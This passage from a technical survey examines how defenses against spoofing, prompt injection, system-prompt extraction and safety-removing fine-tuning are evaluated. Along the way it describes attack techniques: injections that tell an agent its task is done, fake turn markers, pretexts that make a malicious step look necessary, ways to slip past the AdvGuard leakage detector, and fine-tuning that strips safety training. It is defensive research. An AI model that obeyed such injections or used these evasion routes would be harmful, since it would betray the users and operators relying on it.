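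A17 also shows why the result on the worst-scoring family needs closer examination. It was the hardest attack to detect, but it barely fooled the speaker-verification system, whose error rate rose only from 2.48 to 3.92 percent. The challenge's main measure was a cost that combines the errors of both systems, where a value of 1 means that the detector is useless. The winning entry had a cost of 0.069 over all attacks and 0.442 on A17. But even a perfect detector would have had a cost of 0.422 on A17, because the measure also counts the verification system's own mistakes. Almost all of the winner's cost on A17 therefore came from the verification system. The best entry that used a single detector had a cost of 0.991 on A17, so its detector was nearly useless against that attack. A10 would still be a greater threat to a bank, because it was hard to detect and also fooled the verification system.

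### How later work labels the same attacks

Researchers still train and test on the 2019 data, but they disagree about whether its training and test attacks overlap. *Not All Attacks Are Learned Equally in Speech Deepfake Detection* (2026) calls the test set "fully disjoint" from the training set, which contradicts the organizers' account of A16 and A19. *Spooftral* (2026) correctly counts 11 unseen attacks and two overlapping ones. Another dataset, SpoofCeleb, has a middle category like the one Nautsch and colleagues added. *ELEAT-SAGA* (2026) describes six of SpoofCeleb's attacks as "partially known" or as variants in configuration.

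The latest challenge, ASVspoof 5, removed the overlap between named attacks. According to *A Training-Efficient Transformer-Based Anti-Spoofing Network for Logical Access in ASVspoof 5* (2026), the organizers used eight attacks for training, eight different ones for development and 16 different ones for the final test. Counting families is still a matter of judgment. *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025) describes the eight training attacks as distinct text-to-speech methods, but *Improving Out-of-Domain Audio Deepfake Detection via Layer Selection and Fusion* (2025) notes that only four text-to-speech systems produced them.

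MaryTTS, the program used for S10, is among the attacks in the new final test. In *Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR* (2026), it was again one of the attacks that the proposed system had difficulty distinguishing from genuine speech, along with six attacks that add adversarial changes to the audio.

### Auditing a paper for overlap

If a paper names its attacks, a reader can check it for family overlap in an afternoon. The reader first lists every attack in the training set and every attack in the test set, with the number of inputs for each. The training list should also include attacks the developer used to tune settings or choose a threshold and, if the defense builds on a public detector, the attacks in that detector's training data.

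Next, the reader traces each attack to the program, template or dataset it came from. Names are a poor guide, since A04 and A16, for example, are the same algorithm. Later papers may also describe a dataset wrongly, so it is best to consult the people who built it. For text, a search for exact duplicates will miss shared templates, but replacing all names, files and addresses with placeholders before comparing the messages will catch many of them.

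The reader then marks the closest grade of overlap for each test attack, preferably before looking at the scores, because someone who has seen them may be tempted to draw the boundary where it gives the expected answer. Finally, the reader recomputes the score without the overlapping attacks, once for each plausible boundary. This gives the following average error rates for the two ASVspoof 2019 baselines.

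| Test attacks counted | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| All 13 | 6.30% | 6.29% |
| Without A16 and A19 | 7.44% | 5.59% |
| Only the five with no close match | 10.48% | 5.98% |

The two detectors are tied over all 13 attacks, but B2 is clearly ahead once the known attacks are removed. B2's average improves because the removed attacks include A16 and A19, which it detected poorly even though their algorithms were in its training data. The last row is less certain because it depends on a looser reading of the descriptions and A13 alone accounts for half of B1's average.

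Many papers give only a pooled detection rate. If the reader knows the share $w$ of test inputs from familiar families and can find the detection rate on them, perhaps from the developer's validation results, the rate on the remaining families is

$$r_{\text{unseen}} = \frac{R - w\, r_{\text{seen}}}{1 - w}.$$

For the invented detector, with $R = 0.852$ and $w = 0.8$, a rate of 99 percent on familiar attacks implies 30 percent on unfamiliar attacks. If the familiar rate were 90 percent, the same pooled score would imply 66 percent on unfamiliar attacks. A referee who can't find the familiar rate in the paper should ask for it.

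Recomputing the score without the familiar attacks can't show how much the familiarity helped. B1's training data included MaryTTS speech (attack A04), and B1 made no errors on A16, which also uses MaryTTS. But Paul and colleagues tested a detector that used the same type of audio features and was trained without MaryTTS speech. Its error rate on S10, the MaryTTS attack from 2015, was only 0.94 percent, so the features may explain B1's result on A16 more than the overlap does. Finding out would require retraining B1 without A04 and testing it on A16 again.

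## Testing on attack families left out of training

A leave-one-family-out test shows how much a detector's performance depends on having trained on the same family of attacks. The evaluator removes one attack family from the training data, retrains the detector, and measures its detection rate on that family alone.

### The protocol

The evaluator first chooses what to leave out of training: a dataset, everything generated by one attack program, every attack that uses one mechanism, or everything collected after a certain date. A company that wants to know how well its email filter will keep working over time might leave out the latest months of injections. If it is worried about new attack mechanisms, it should leave out every attack that uses one of the known mechanisms.

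The evaluator must also remove attacks closely related to the chosen ones. If paraphrases of a left-out injection stay in the training data under another label, the filter has still trained on that family. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, avoids this by assigning each source text and all its paraphrases and disguised versions to the same side of the split. As in the audit described earlier, the rule also covers tuning data and the training data of any public detector the filter builds on.

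Next, the evaluator retrains the filter and sets its alarm threshold on harmless messages that appear in neither the training data nor the test. Let $A_f$ be the attacks in family $f$, $s_{-f}(x)$ the score that the retrained filter gives message $x$, and $t_{-f}$ the score that 1 percent of the separate harmless messages exceed. The detection rate on the left-out family is

$$r_{-f} = \frac{1}{|A_f|}\sum_{x \in A_f} \mathbf{1}\big[s_{-f}(x) > t_{-f}\big],$$

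which is the share of those attacks that score above the threshold. The evaluator repeats this for every family and with several random seeds, which change the sampled data and the model's starting weights, then reports each family separately.

Comparing $r_{-f}$ with the rate when $f$ stays in training shows how much familiarity with $f$ raised the score. Some of the difference may come from having fewer training attacks, so a useful control is to remove the same number of attacks at random instead.

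### Leaving out whole datasets

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) ran this kind of test on classifiers that detect malicious prompts. Each classifier is a linear model that scores a prompt from the internal state of a language model, which was Llama-3.1-8B in the main experiments. The 18 datasets contain about 105,000 prompts, 47 percent of them malicious. The prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, injections and attempts to extract a password, along with ordinary questions and office emails. Fomin merged two datasets that shared a goal and a system prompt, which left 17 to hold out.

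In ordinary cross-validation, the evaluator shuffles all the prompts, divides them into five parts, and tests a classifier on each part after training it on the other four. The AUC was 0.996 with this method, close to perfect separation of malicious and harmless prompts. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin left out one dataset at a time. The drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points across four language models.

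The lower figure comes from pooling the scores of 17 separately trained classifiers, which may give different scores to equally suspicious prompts. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets, so differences in scale between the classifiers could explain part of the drop. The next table compares accuracy on each dataset separately, using a threshold of 0.5 for all of them.

| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy with the dataset in training | Accuracy with it left out | Drop in points |
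|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks, hijacked instructions and harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | Jailbreaks, role-playing and harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | Ordinary office emails | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | Overridden instructions and harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
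| SafeGuard | Manipulated context and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns use different samples from each dataset, so small differences between them mean little. The Enron row matters most for an email filter. All the Enron messages are harmless, and the classifier's false-positive rate on them rose from 0.8 to 17.4 percent when its training data contained no Enron mail. A developer who leaves only attacks out of training would miss this problem.

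Results also depended on the language model. When the InjecAgent dataset was left out of training, the classifier built on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9 percent of the dataset's attacks, while the one built on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

### Do classifiers learn where a prompt came from?

Six of Fomin's datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts, so a classifier can label a prompt from any of them correctly by recognizing which dataset it came from. Every Mosscap prompt, for example, includes the same system prompt about a secret password. A classifier could flag all of them based on that text, regardless of what the attacker wrote.

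To see whether the internal state used by the malicious-prompt classifier contained enough information to identify a prompt's source dataset, Fomin trained another classifier on it. This classifier named the correct dataset 89.1 percent of the time. Accuracy rose to 96.6 percent with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the internal state into many simpler parts. Random guessing among the 18 datasets would be right 5.6 percent of the time.

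This shows only that a classifier could use the source. Emails and math questions differ in ways that any good filter would detect. Fomin also found that 14 of the 50 most influential autoencoder features lost at least half their weight, or reversed their effect, when some dataset was left out. But removing those features changed the average AUC by only 0.1 points, and Fomin does not claim that they cause the gap.

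In another experiment, Fomin removed the 16 directions in the internal state that best identified the source. Accuracy on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 points overall, while removing 16 random directions barely changed it. Removing the source directions raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one set of email injections and lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Information about the source therefore seems to overlap with information about the attack, which would make it hard to remove one without damaging the other. None of the seven standard remedies Fomin tried raised accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

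Single-label datasets cannot explain the whole gap either. The average gap was still 12.5 points on five datasets that contain reasonable numbers of both attacks and harmless prompts.

### A new dataset may contain an old trick

A filter can do well on a test that leaves a dataset out of training and badly on one that leaves out an attack mechanism, or the reverse. Leaving out a dataset removes its formatting, topics and authors, but other datasets may contain attacks that work the same way. If every attack that uses a particular mechanism is left out instead, the messages around those attacks may still come from datasets used in training.

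Fomin also left out whole categories of prompts, which is a step toward leaving out mechanisms.

| Category | Accuracy, one dataset left out at a time | Accuracy, whole category left out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

The drop for harmful requests is large because the category consists of two datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench, with very similar prompts. When Fomin left out only one, the classifier could still learn from the other.

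The small drop for jailbreaks is less informative because Jayavibhav and Qualifire, which contain jailbreaks but don't belong to the jailbreak category, presumably stayed in the training data. The one-point differences may also be noise, since the figure for indirect injections is 62.3 percent in the first column but 66.7 percent in the paper's main results. These categories are broader than attack families as defined earlier. "Indirect injection" describes how the text reaches the model, and two indirect injections can use different tricks.

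Harmless datasets can overlap too. Fomin found that 10.5 percent of the data were exact duplicates across datasets, all of them harmless prompts. When one harmless dataset is left out, any copies of its prompts in the other datasets remain in training, so the measured false-positive rate is probably too low.

### Altered attacks and new families

Developers sometimes test a detector on altered versions of known attacks and treat the result as evidence that it will catch new attacks. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, planned to test network intrusion detectors this way, using attack families left out of training only to check the method. The two tests gave such different results that the difference became the subject of the study.

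An intrusion detector examines flows, which are numerical summaries of network connections. Zaro used a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a public collection of recorded traffic, and removed about 385,000 flows, nearly all exact duplicates. Of the four detectors, Random Forest and XGBoost combine many decision trees, and the other two are small neural networks. Zaro set each detector's threshold so that it would raise an alarm on 1 percent of 20,000 separate harmless flows. All four detectors caught at least 99.9 percent of attacks from families in their training data.

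In the test with altered attacks, the attacker could change 42 of the 82 numbers that describe a flow, mainly those a sender can influence, such as packet sizes and timing. The largest change counted in the main result roughly doubles a typical number. Zaro ran several attacks, including ones that query the detector for its score, and kept the lowest detection rate. For the other test, Zaro retrained each detector with one attack family left out at a time. The table gives the average detection rates over five seeds.

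| Test | Random Forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered known attacks, worst case | 99.7% | 99.7% | 90.9% | 94.6% |
| DoS left out | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| DDoS left out | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Port scanning left out | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Password guessing left out | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Botnet left out | 94.0% | 20.6% | 28.5% | 17.6% |
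| Web attacks left out | 58.8% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 6.2% |
| Average over the six left-out families | 76.2% | 40.2% | 25.8% | 22.8% |

The detectors caught between 91 and nearly 100 percent of altered attacks, but only 23 to 76 percent of attacks from unseen families. Scores on altered attacks were also a poor way to rank the detectors. Random Forest and XGBoost tied at 99.7 percent, but Random Forest caught almost twice as many attacks from unseen families.

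A weak attack can't explain the result for the two tree-based detectors. Zaro used an exact solver on a sample of flows to look for any permitted change that would avoid an alarm, and proved that no such change existed for at least 99.8 percent of the flows.

The rows for botnets and web attacks are unreliable because they are based on 221 and 32 test flows per seed, respectively. Without them, the averages range from 28 to 76 percent, so the gap remains. On a second traffic collection, Random Forest averaged 83 percent, XGBoost 71 percent and the 1D-CNN 28 percent, while all three still caught over 96 percent of altered attacks.

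### Why every detector caught unseen DDoS

A denial-of-service (DoS) attack overwhelms a target, often with traffic, and a distributed one (DDoS) does so from many machines. When Zaro left DDoS out of the training data, DoS stayed in. Zaro suggests that the two produce similar traffic volumes, so the detectors had already trained on a similar attack.

The resemblance between DoS and DDoS helped the neural networks in only one direction. When the training data included DDoS but not DoS, they caught about 4 percent of DoS flows, while XGBoost caught 97.9 percent and Random Forest 98.8 percent. An evaluator therefore can't assume that if training on one family helps a model detect another, the reverse is also true.

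The choice of boundary between families also affects the average. The DDoS row contributes 16.7 points to each detector's average over the six families. Without it, the FT-Transformer's average would fall from 22.8 to 7.4 percent. Treating DoS and DDoS as a single family would mean leaving both out of training together, an experiment that Zaro does not report.

### How AUC hid the failures

With port scanning left out, XGBoost had an AUC of 0.949 but caught only 10 percent of the scans. Both figures are correct, as a simplified example shows. Suppose that 10 percent of attacks score higher than every harmless flow, and that the other 90 percent score higher than 94 percent of harmless flows. The AUC is then

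$$0.10 \times 1 + 0.90 \times 0.94 = 0.946.$$

If the threshold is set so that only 1 percent of harmless flows raise an alarm, the detector catches the first group and misses the second. To catch both, the operator would have to accept alarms on 6 percent of harmless flows. On a network with a million harmless flows a day, that means 60,000 daily false alarms instead of 10,000.

Averaged over attack families, the AUC was 0.963 for Random Forest and 0.966 for XGBoost. These averages would make XGBoost look slightly better, although it caught far fewer unseen attacks. Zaro recommends reporting the detection rate at a fixed, realistic false-positive rate alongside AUC.

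The same caution applies to Fomin's AUC of 0.912. At a false-positive rate of 3.0 percent, the classifier caught 60 percent of indirect injections and 56 percent of jailbreaks. At 0.4 percent, it caught about 20 percent of each. These figures may even overstate the classifier's performance, because Fomin chose the thresholds on the same harmless datasets used to measure the false-positive rates.

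### One seed can reverse the result

Random Forest caught 81 to 85 percent of unseen port scans with two of Zaro's five random seeds and 23 to 26 percent with the other three. The FT-Transformer caught 88.2 percent of unseen botnet traffic with one seed and none with the other four. Its average of 17.6 percent is not close to the result of any run, and a study that used only one seed could have reported either 88.2 percent or zero.

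Changing the seed changes the sampled flows and the model's starting weights but gives the detector no information about the missing family. When the result depends on the seed, the detector seems to catch a new attack more or less by accident. Evaluators should publish the result for every seed, since an average with an error margin can make two very different outcomes look like ordinary noise.

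### The harmless data behind the threshold

Leaving an attack family out of training tests a detector on new attacks, but not on the changes in ordinary traffic that it will also face. When Zaro trained three of the detectors on the earliest 70 percent of each family's flows and tested them on the rest, the false-positive rate rose from the intended 1 percent to between 1.4 and 1.6 percent.

Thresholds can also depend heavily on chance. Shire and Kim trained one prompt-injection detector with five seeds and each time chose the threshold that gave the best F1, a score that combines precision and recall, on validation data. The chosen thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, while F1 on the ordinary test hardly changed. The detector probably separated familiar attacks from familiar harmless prompts so well that almost any threshold gave a similar F1. If so, ordinary validation data is little help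 in setting a threshold for messages that are harder to classify.

Shire and Kim tested this with harmless prompts about computer security and related subjects. A detector with an F1 above 0.98 on the ordinary test flagged about a third of the prompts taken from outside sources. For the three types of detector they trained, no threshold kept F1 at 0.95 or higher while keeping false positives on these prompts at 10 percent or lower. Adding difficult harmless examples to the training data nearly eliminated false positives on similar prompts they had written, but most false positives on outside prompts remained. The prompts were deliberately difficult, so these figures don't estimate how often the detector would interrupt ordinary users.

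Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, set a threshold for each of three publicly released detectors at the 99th percentile of its scores on harmless prompts from one dataset. With these thresholds fixed, the detectors missed between 1 and 97 percent of attacks, depending on the detector and the new kind of data. The dataset used to set the thresholds had 399 harmless prompts, so each threshold depended on only about four of them. Because the detectors were already trained, the study tests whether a threshold carries over to new data and doesn't show the effect of leaving an attack family out of training.

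Their scores were also misleading as probabilities. Calibration error measures how far a detector's predicted probabilities are from the observed frequencies. In one of Biswas's tests, with 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents, a detector had an error of 0.06 overall but 0.91 on the attacks alone. A detector that gave every document an attack probability of zero would have an overall error of $60/838$, or about 0.07, and an error of 1 on the attacks. Evaluators who report calibration should therefore give a separate figure for attacks, especially those from left-out families.

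### A detector with 99.98 percent recall on unseen families

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result. Its detector, AdvGuard, is designed to stop users from extracting a system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives a language model. A text classifier first checks each query individually. AdvGuard then links each query to the most similar earlier one in the session, and a second classifier examines unusually large groups of linked queries.

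Nayan and colleagues left each of four attack families out of training in turn, and their detector averaged 99.98 percent recall with no false alarms. Each round used about 2,000 test groups, apparently half of them attacks, so the detector missed about one attack in 4,000.

The four attack families are LeakAgent, PLeak, PromptFuzz, and one from a paper by Zhang and colleagues. They produce queries in different ways. For example, LeakAgent uses reinforcement learning, while PromptFuzz mutates existing prompts. But the second classifier receives only the pattern of links between queries and how similar the linked queries are, not the words themselves. Since all four families supply many related queries, the classifier's inputs may be nearly the same for each.

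Near-perfect recall on every left-out tool could therefore mean that AdvGuard handles new families very well, or that the four tools are effectively a single family for this detector. A more demanding test would leave out every attack that works by repeated rephrasing, or use an attacker whose questions have little in common. The description of the test mentions only groups of queries, so the test may not cover the text classifier, which was trained on a range of known leakage attacks.

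Nayan and colleagues used different harmless prompts for training and testing, but they don't report leaving any source of harmless prompts out of training. The harmless users hardest to distinguish from attackers would be people who repeatedly revise the same essay or program, because they also send many similar queries. In another experiment, which mixed all four attack families into conversations, AdvGuard's false-positive rate was 0.1 percent with one collection of conversations and 3.4 percent with another.

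AdvGuard also did worse on mixed traffic in the paper's main tests, where recall ranged from 91 to 100 percent, even though it had presumably trained on all four families. Leaving out a family should not make detection easier, so the leave-one-family-out test was probably easier for another reason, perhaps because its groups of queries were already separated from the surrounding traffic. The test's result is good evidence that the second classifier transfers between these four tools, but weak evidence about attacks that leave a different pattern.

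### Why an adaptive attack is still necessary

A leave-one-family-out test estimates how well a detector handles an unfamiliar attack from someone who isn't trying to evade that detector. An adaptive test includes an attacker who is trying to evade it, but most searches start from a known attack and try similar ones, so they may never find an attack from a very different family.

Success in one test doesn't guarantee success in the other. XGBoost was almost impossible to evade when known attacks were changed within Zaro's limits, yet it missed 60 percent of attacks from unseen families. The 1D-CNN caught all unseen DDoS flows, but its detection rate on known attacks fell to 18.7 percent when Zaro let the attacker multiply a typical number by about five. Zaro regards changes that large as a stress test and does not claim that a real attacker could make them.

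The worst-case success rate $S^*$ defined at the start in principle covers both kinds of failure, because an adaptive attacker with no limits could also invent a new family. But testers can only measure the attacks they think of. Leaving out a known family lets them test the retrained detector on an attack its developer had no chance to prepare for, even if nobody on the testing team could have invented that attack.

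AdvGuard has passed the first kind of test but has not undergone a full version of the second. Nayan and colleagues placed it between two of the attack tools and their target, and very little of the hidden prompts leaked, even though the tools could adjust to its refusals. However, the tools' developers had not designed them to evade AdvGuard. An attacker who knew the design would try to make successive queries less similar, or keep each group below the 30 queries that the second classifier needs. Nayan and colleagues argue that paraphrasing and using several identities would both make extraction less efficient, but they report no test of either.

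Failing either test refutes a general claim of robustness, so an evaluator can start with the faster one. For small detectors, that is usually leaving attack families out of training, since Zaro's main experiments, with four detectors and five seeds, took 76 minutes on one graphics processor. For a large language model that takes days to retrain, an adaptive attack may be faster.

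## Testing defenses that were trained on attacks

Developers often train a model to resist attacks that have worked against it, which is called adversarial training. The trained model will probably stop similar attacks even if it is no harder to break in other ways. An evaluator therefore needs to know which attacks went into the training, how the developers made them, and who chose the attacks for the test.

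### Stored attacks and fresh attacks

In the simplest version, the developer collects attacks $x'_1, \dots, x'_n$ with their correct answers $y_j$ and looks for model weights $\theta$ that minimize the average loss on this stored set:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac1n \sum_{j=1}^n L\big(f_\theta(x'_j), y_j\big).$$

StruQ and Meta SecAlign train models on ready-made injections. The attacks stay the same while the model changes, so the model can learn to recognize their wording or format. The developer also never sees which new attacks would work against the partly trained model.

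The alternative is to generate fresh attacks inside the training loop. For each batch of data, the program attacks the current model, updates the weights on the results, and then attacks the updated model. If $B(x)$ is the set of altered inputs that the training attack may produce from $x$, the aim is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in B(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x'), y\big)\Big].$$

This usually gives better protection, but the formula rewards the model only for resisting attacks in $B(x)$. Suppose the training attack may change every color value of an image by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255 (an $L_\infty$ limit). A 224 by 224 pixel image has 150,528 color values, so the total change, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes, can reach $8\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 3{,}104$. Another attacker may make a total change of up to 2,400 (an $L_2$ limit). That attacker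 can switch 88 values from 0 to 255 and leave the rest alone, since $255\sqrt{88} \approx 2{,}392$. This total is smaller than the training attack's maximum, but the training never included an image with such large changes to individual values.

The loop also replaces the true maximum with whatever a quick attack finds. If that attack is weak, the model learns to stop a weak attack, as happened to the thermometer-encoding defense described earlier.

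### ImageNet-UA and the wrong way to choose a model

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, measured how far this kind of protection extends. They adversarially trained 48 image classifiers on freshly generated attacks, usually with ten steps each, and tested them against 200-step attacks. Their benchmark, ImageNet-UA, consists of six attacks meant only for testing. One warps the image, one alters its compressed form, two add optimized fog or snow, one overlays a noise texture, and one changes pixels within a limit on the sum of all the changes.

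Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so Kang and colleagues compare each model with the best accuracy that training on the test attack itself can achieve. For attack $A$ at six sizes $\epsilon_1, \dots, \epsilon_6$, the score is

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_k \mathrm{Acc}(A, \epsilon_k)}{\sum_k \mathrm{ATA}(A, \epsilon_k)},$$

where Acc is the model's accuracy under attack and ATA is that best accuracy. The unforeseen score in the table is the average over the six reserved attacks.

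| Training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Score against $L_\infty$ attacks | Unforeseen score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| $L_\infty$, size 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| $L_\infty$, size 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| $L_\infty$, size 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| $L_\infty$, size 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| $L_\infty$, size 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| $L_2$, size 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

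A developer who tested only with $L_\infty$ attacks would choose the model trained at size 16. Compared with the model trained at size 4, it scores 17 points higher against the familiar attack, but almost five points lower against the unforeseen ones and nine points lower on ordinary accuracy. Training beyond size 4 seems to fit the model to one kind of distortion and make it less robust to the others.

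Some protection carried over to the reserved attacks. Training on $L_2$ attacks raised the unforeseen score from 14.0 to 50.7 and helped substantially against every reserved attack except fog. Adding a second, related type of attack, $L_\infty$, doubled the computation but raised the best score only to 50.9. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of ordinary image edits instead of attacks, raised one network's score from 13.2 to 23.2 without reducing ordinary accuracy.

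One weakness of the benchmark is that its six attacks are public, so they remain unforeseen only as long as developers follow Kang and colleagues' advice not to train on them.

### Seven thousand injections and a weaker defense

Developers of AI agents now use attack programs to produce training data in bulk. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether a program that finds more working attacks also yields a better defense. He and colleagues ran two published reinforcement-learning attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks. They stored every injection that hijacked the undefended agent, then trained the agent on those injections.

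The agent was trained in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to copy the actions it took when no injection was present. In reinforcement learning, the agent generates new actions and is rewarded for finishing the user's task without obeying the injection, but the injections still come from the stored set.

The test used 40 tasks from AgentDojo and three attacks that were not in the training data. ChatInject is a static attack that imitates the markers separating one speaker's turn from another's. TAP and the genetic search rewrite an injection up to about 250 times. Nasr and colleagues used the same genetic search program against published defenses. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks were hijacked by the most successful of the three attacks. The last column is for PIPETTE's own attack program.

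| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| *Stored injections, Qwen3-4B* | *4,282* | *7,132* | *8,299* |
| *Stored injections, Llama-3.1-8B* | *1,671* | *1,783* | *2,112* |

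On Qwen3-4B, PISmith had broken 69 percent of the practice tasks and RL-Hammer 33 percent. But among agents trained with reinforcement learning, the strongest test attack succeeded on 19 tasks against the agent trained on PISmith's 7,132 injections and on 11 against the agent trained on RL-Hammer's 4,282.

Training on PISmith's data produced the weaker defense in three of the four set-ups, but the difference is large only in this one. The others differ by one or two tasks, and on Llama the two stored sets were nearly the same size. Even the gap between 19 and 11 could be luck, since a gap of eight or more would appear about 11 percent of the time if the two agents were equally easy to hijack and the tasks were independent. The agent trained on RL-Hammer's data also completed fewer ordinary tasks, 53 of 97 compared with 59, and an agent may be harder to hijack simply because it does less.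 The results support the claim that thousands of extra successful attacks brought no visible benefit, but they are weaker evidence that the extra attacks did harm.

### Many wordings of one trick

He and colleagues suspect that the attack programs kept reusing a few tricks. One such trick might be to tell the agent that it has already finished the user's task and should move on to the next one. A program that earns the same reward for every success gets no extra reward for finding a second trick once the first one works.

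PISmith and RL-Hammer both try to encourage varied attacks, but they measure variety by wording. PISmith rewards randomness in word choice and reduces that reward once attacks start to succeed. RL-Hammer can reward injections for differing from one another in wording or in a numerical summary of the whole text. The RL-Hammer paper reports that the attacker earned this reward by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

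To measure variety of technique, He and colleagues had a small language model explain how each successful injection redirected the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They converted the explanations into vectors and looked for 32 basic techniques that could reproduce each vector $x$ as a combination of only a few of them:

$$x \approx \gamma_1 d_1 + \gamma_2 d_2 + \dots + \gamma_{32} d_{32}, \qquad \text{most } \gamma_k = 0.$$

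Another model then graded, from 0 to 1, how fully the known techniques explained a new injection. On Qwen3-4B, the score for RL-Hammer's collection of techniques on unseen ChatInject attacks leveled off near 0.20. PISmith's score stopped rising after the first two of nine intervals.

PIPETTE uses the same grade to set a reward. If $e$ is the grade for how well known techniques explain a new injection, the program earns an extra $1-e$ when the injection works and nothing when it fails. A working injection graded 0.9 earns 0.1, while one graded 0.2 earns 0.8. With this reward, the collection's score on ChatInject rose to about 0.60.

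The larger collections also had more varied techniques, so size, variety or both could explain why PIPETTE's collection, the largest, gave the best defense in every set-up. PIPETTE also practiced on 12 tasks per training step, while the other two programs used four, and this variety of tasks may also have helped. He et al. acknowledge the differences in size and sampling, and don't claim that narrow coverage is the only cause of the gap. They have not checked the grader against human judgment.

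### Two defenses that static attacks could not separate

The complete PIPETTE defense also trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request before taking it. The next table compares it with other trained defenses. The static column averages results over five attacks, each run on 420 tasks, and the search columns use the same 40 tasks as before.

| Model | Defense | Static attacks | TAP | Genetic search |
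|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 13.5% | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| | Meta SecAlign | 0.8% | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| | PIPETTE | 0.4% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 17.7% | 40% | 70% |
| | SecOPD | 0.5% | 15% | 30% |
| | PIPETTE | 0.5% | 2.5% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | None | 47.3% | 50% | 92.5% |
| | PIPETTE | 2.2% | 5% | 10% |

On Qwen3.6-27B, static attacks succeeded equally rarely against SecOPD and PIPETTE, but the genetic search broke SecOPD six times as often.

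Part of the rise from static to search attacks comes from the choice of tasks. He and colleagues picked the 40 tasks because static attacks had already hijacked them on an undefended Qwen3-4B. The rows for Llama also deserve caution, because the search was weak even without a defense. On undefended Llama, the static attack ChatInject alone hijacked 30 percent of the 420 tasks, while the genetic search hijacked only 17.5 percent of the 40. The search results on defended Llama are therefore weak evidence about the defenses.

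The searches used a small attacker model with 4 billion parameters and the programs' public prompts. They responded to the agent's behavior but were not designed to defeat PIPETTE. An attacker who knew about the check that precedes each action would present the malicious step as necessary for the user's request, a pretext that had already worked well against other defenses. The training and test tasks also overlap somewhat, because the practice benchmark extends AgentDojo. Both include email and banking tools, and some injections in both try to transfer money to the attacker. A score of 10 percent or less is still a good result on this test.

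He and colleagues also collected all their attacks before the defense existed. They point out that a single pass like this can't reveal weaknesses that appear only in the trained agent.

### Safeguards that an attacker can retrain

When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune the model to undo its safety training. A tamper-resistant safeguard is meant to survive this. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, proposed one called TAR, which applies adversarial training to the weights. At each training step, the program fine-tunes a copy of the model as an attacker would, measures how harmful the result is, and adjusts the original so that the same attack would achieve less:

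$$\min_\theta \; \lambda_1\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{harm}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_2\, L_{\text{useful}}(\theta).$$

The second term preserves the model's ordinary abilities. Each attack is new because it starts from the current weights, but all of them are 64-step fine-tuning attacks.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR with up to 26 attacks, again all forms of fine-tuning. The attacks varied the data, learning rate, optimizer and other settings, and usually ran for 500 steps. They measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions related to dangerous knowledge, where guessing gives 25 percent. On biosecurity, the undefended model scored 70.5 percent. The model with TAR scored 28.1 percent before attack and an average of 35.2 percent across the 26 attacks. Models with the other safeguards in the main comparison all scored more than 61 percent after attack. But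 someone who wants the knowledge back needs only the most effective attack, so the average matters less than the highest score. Tamirisa and colleagues also found that TAR was less reliable against attacks that train a small set of added parameters.

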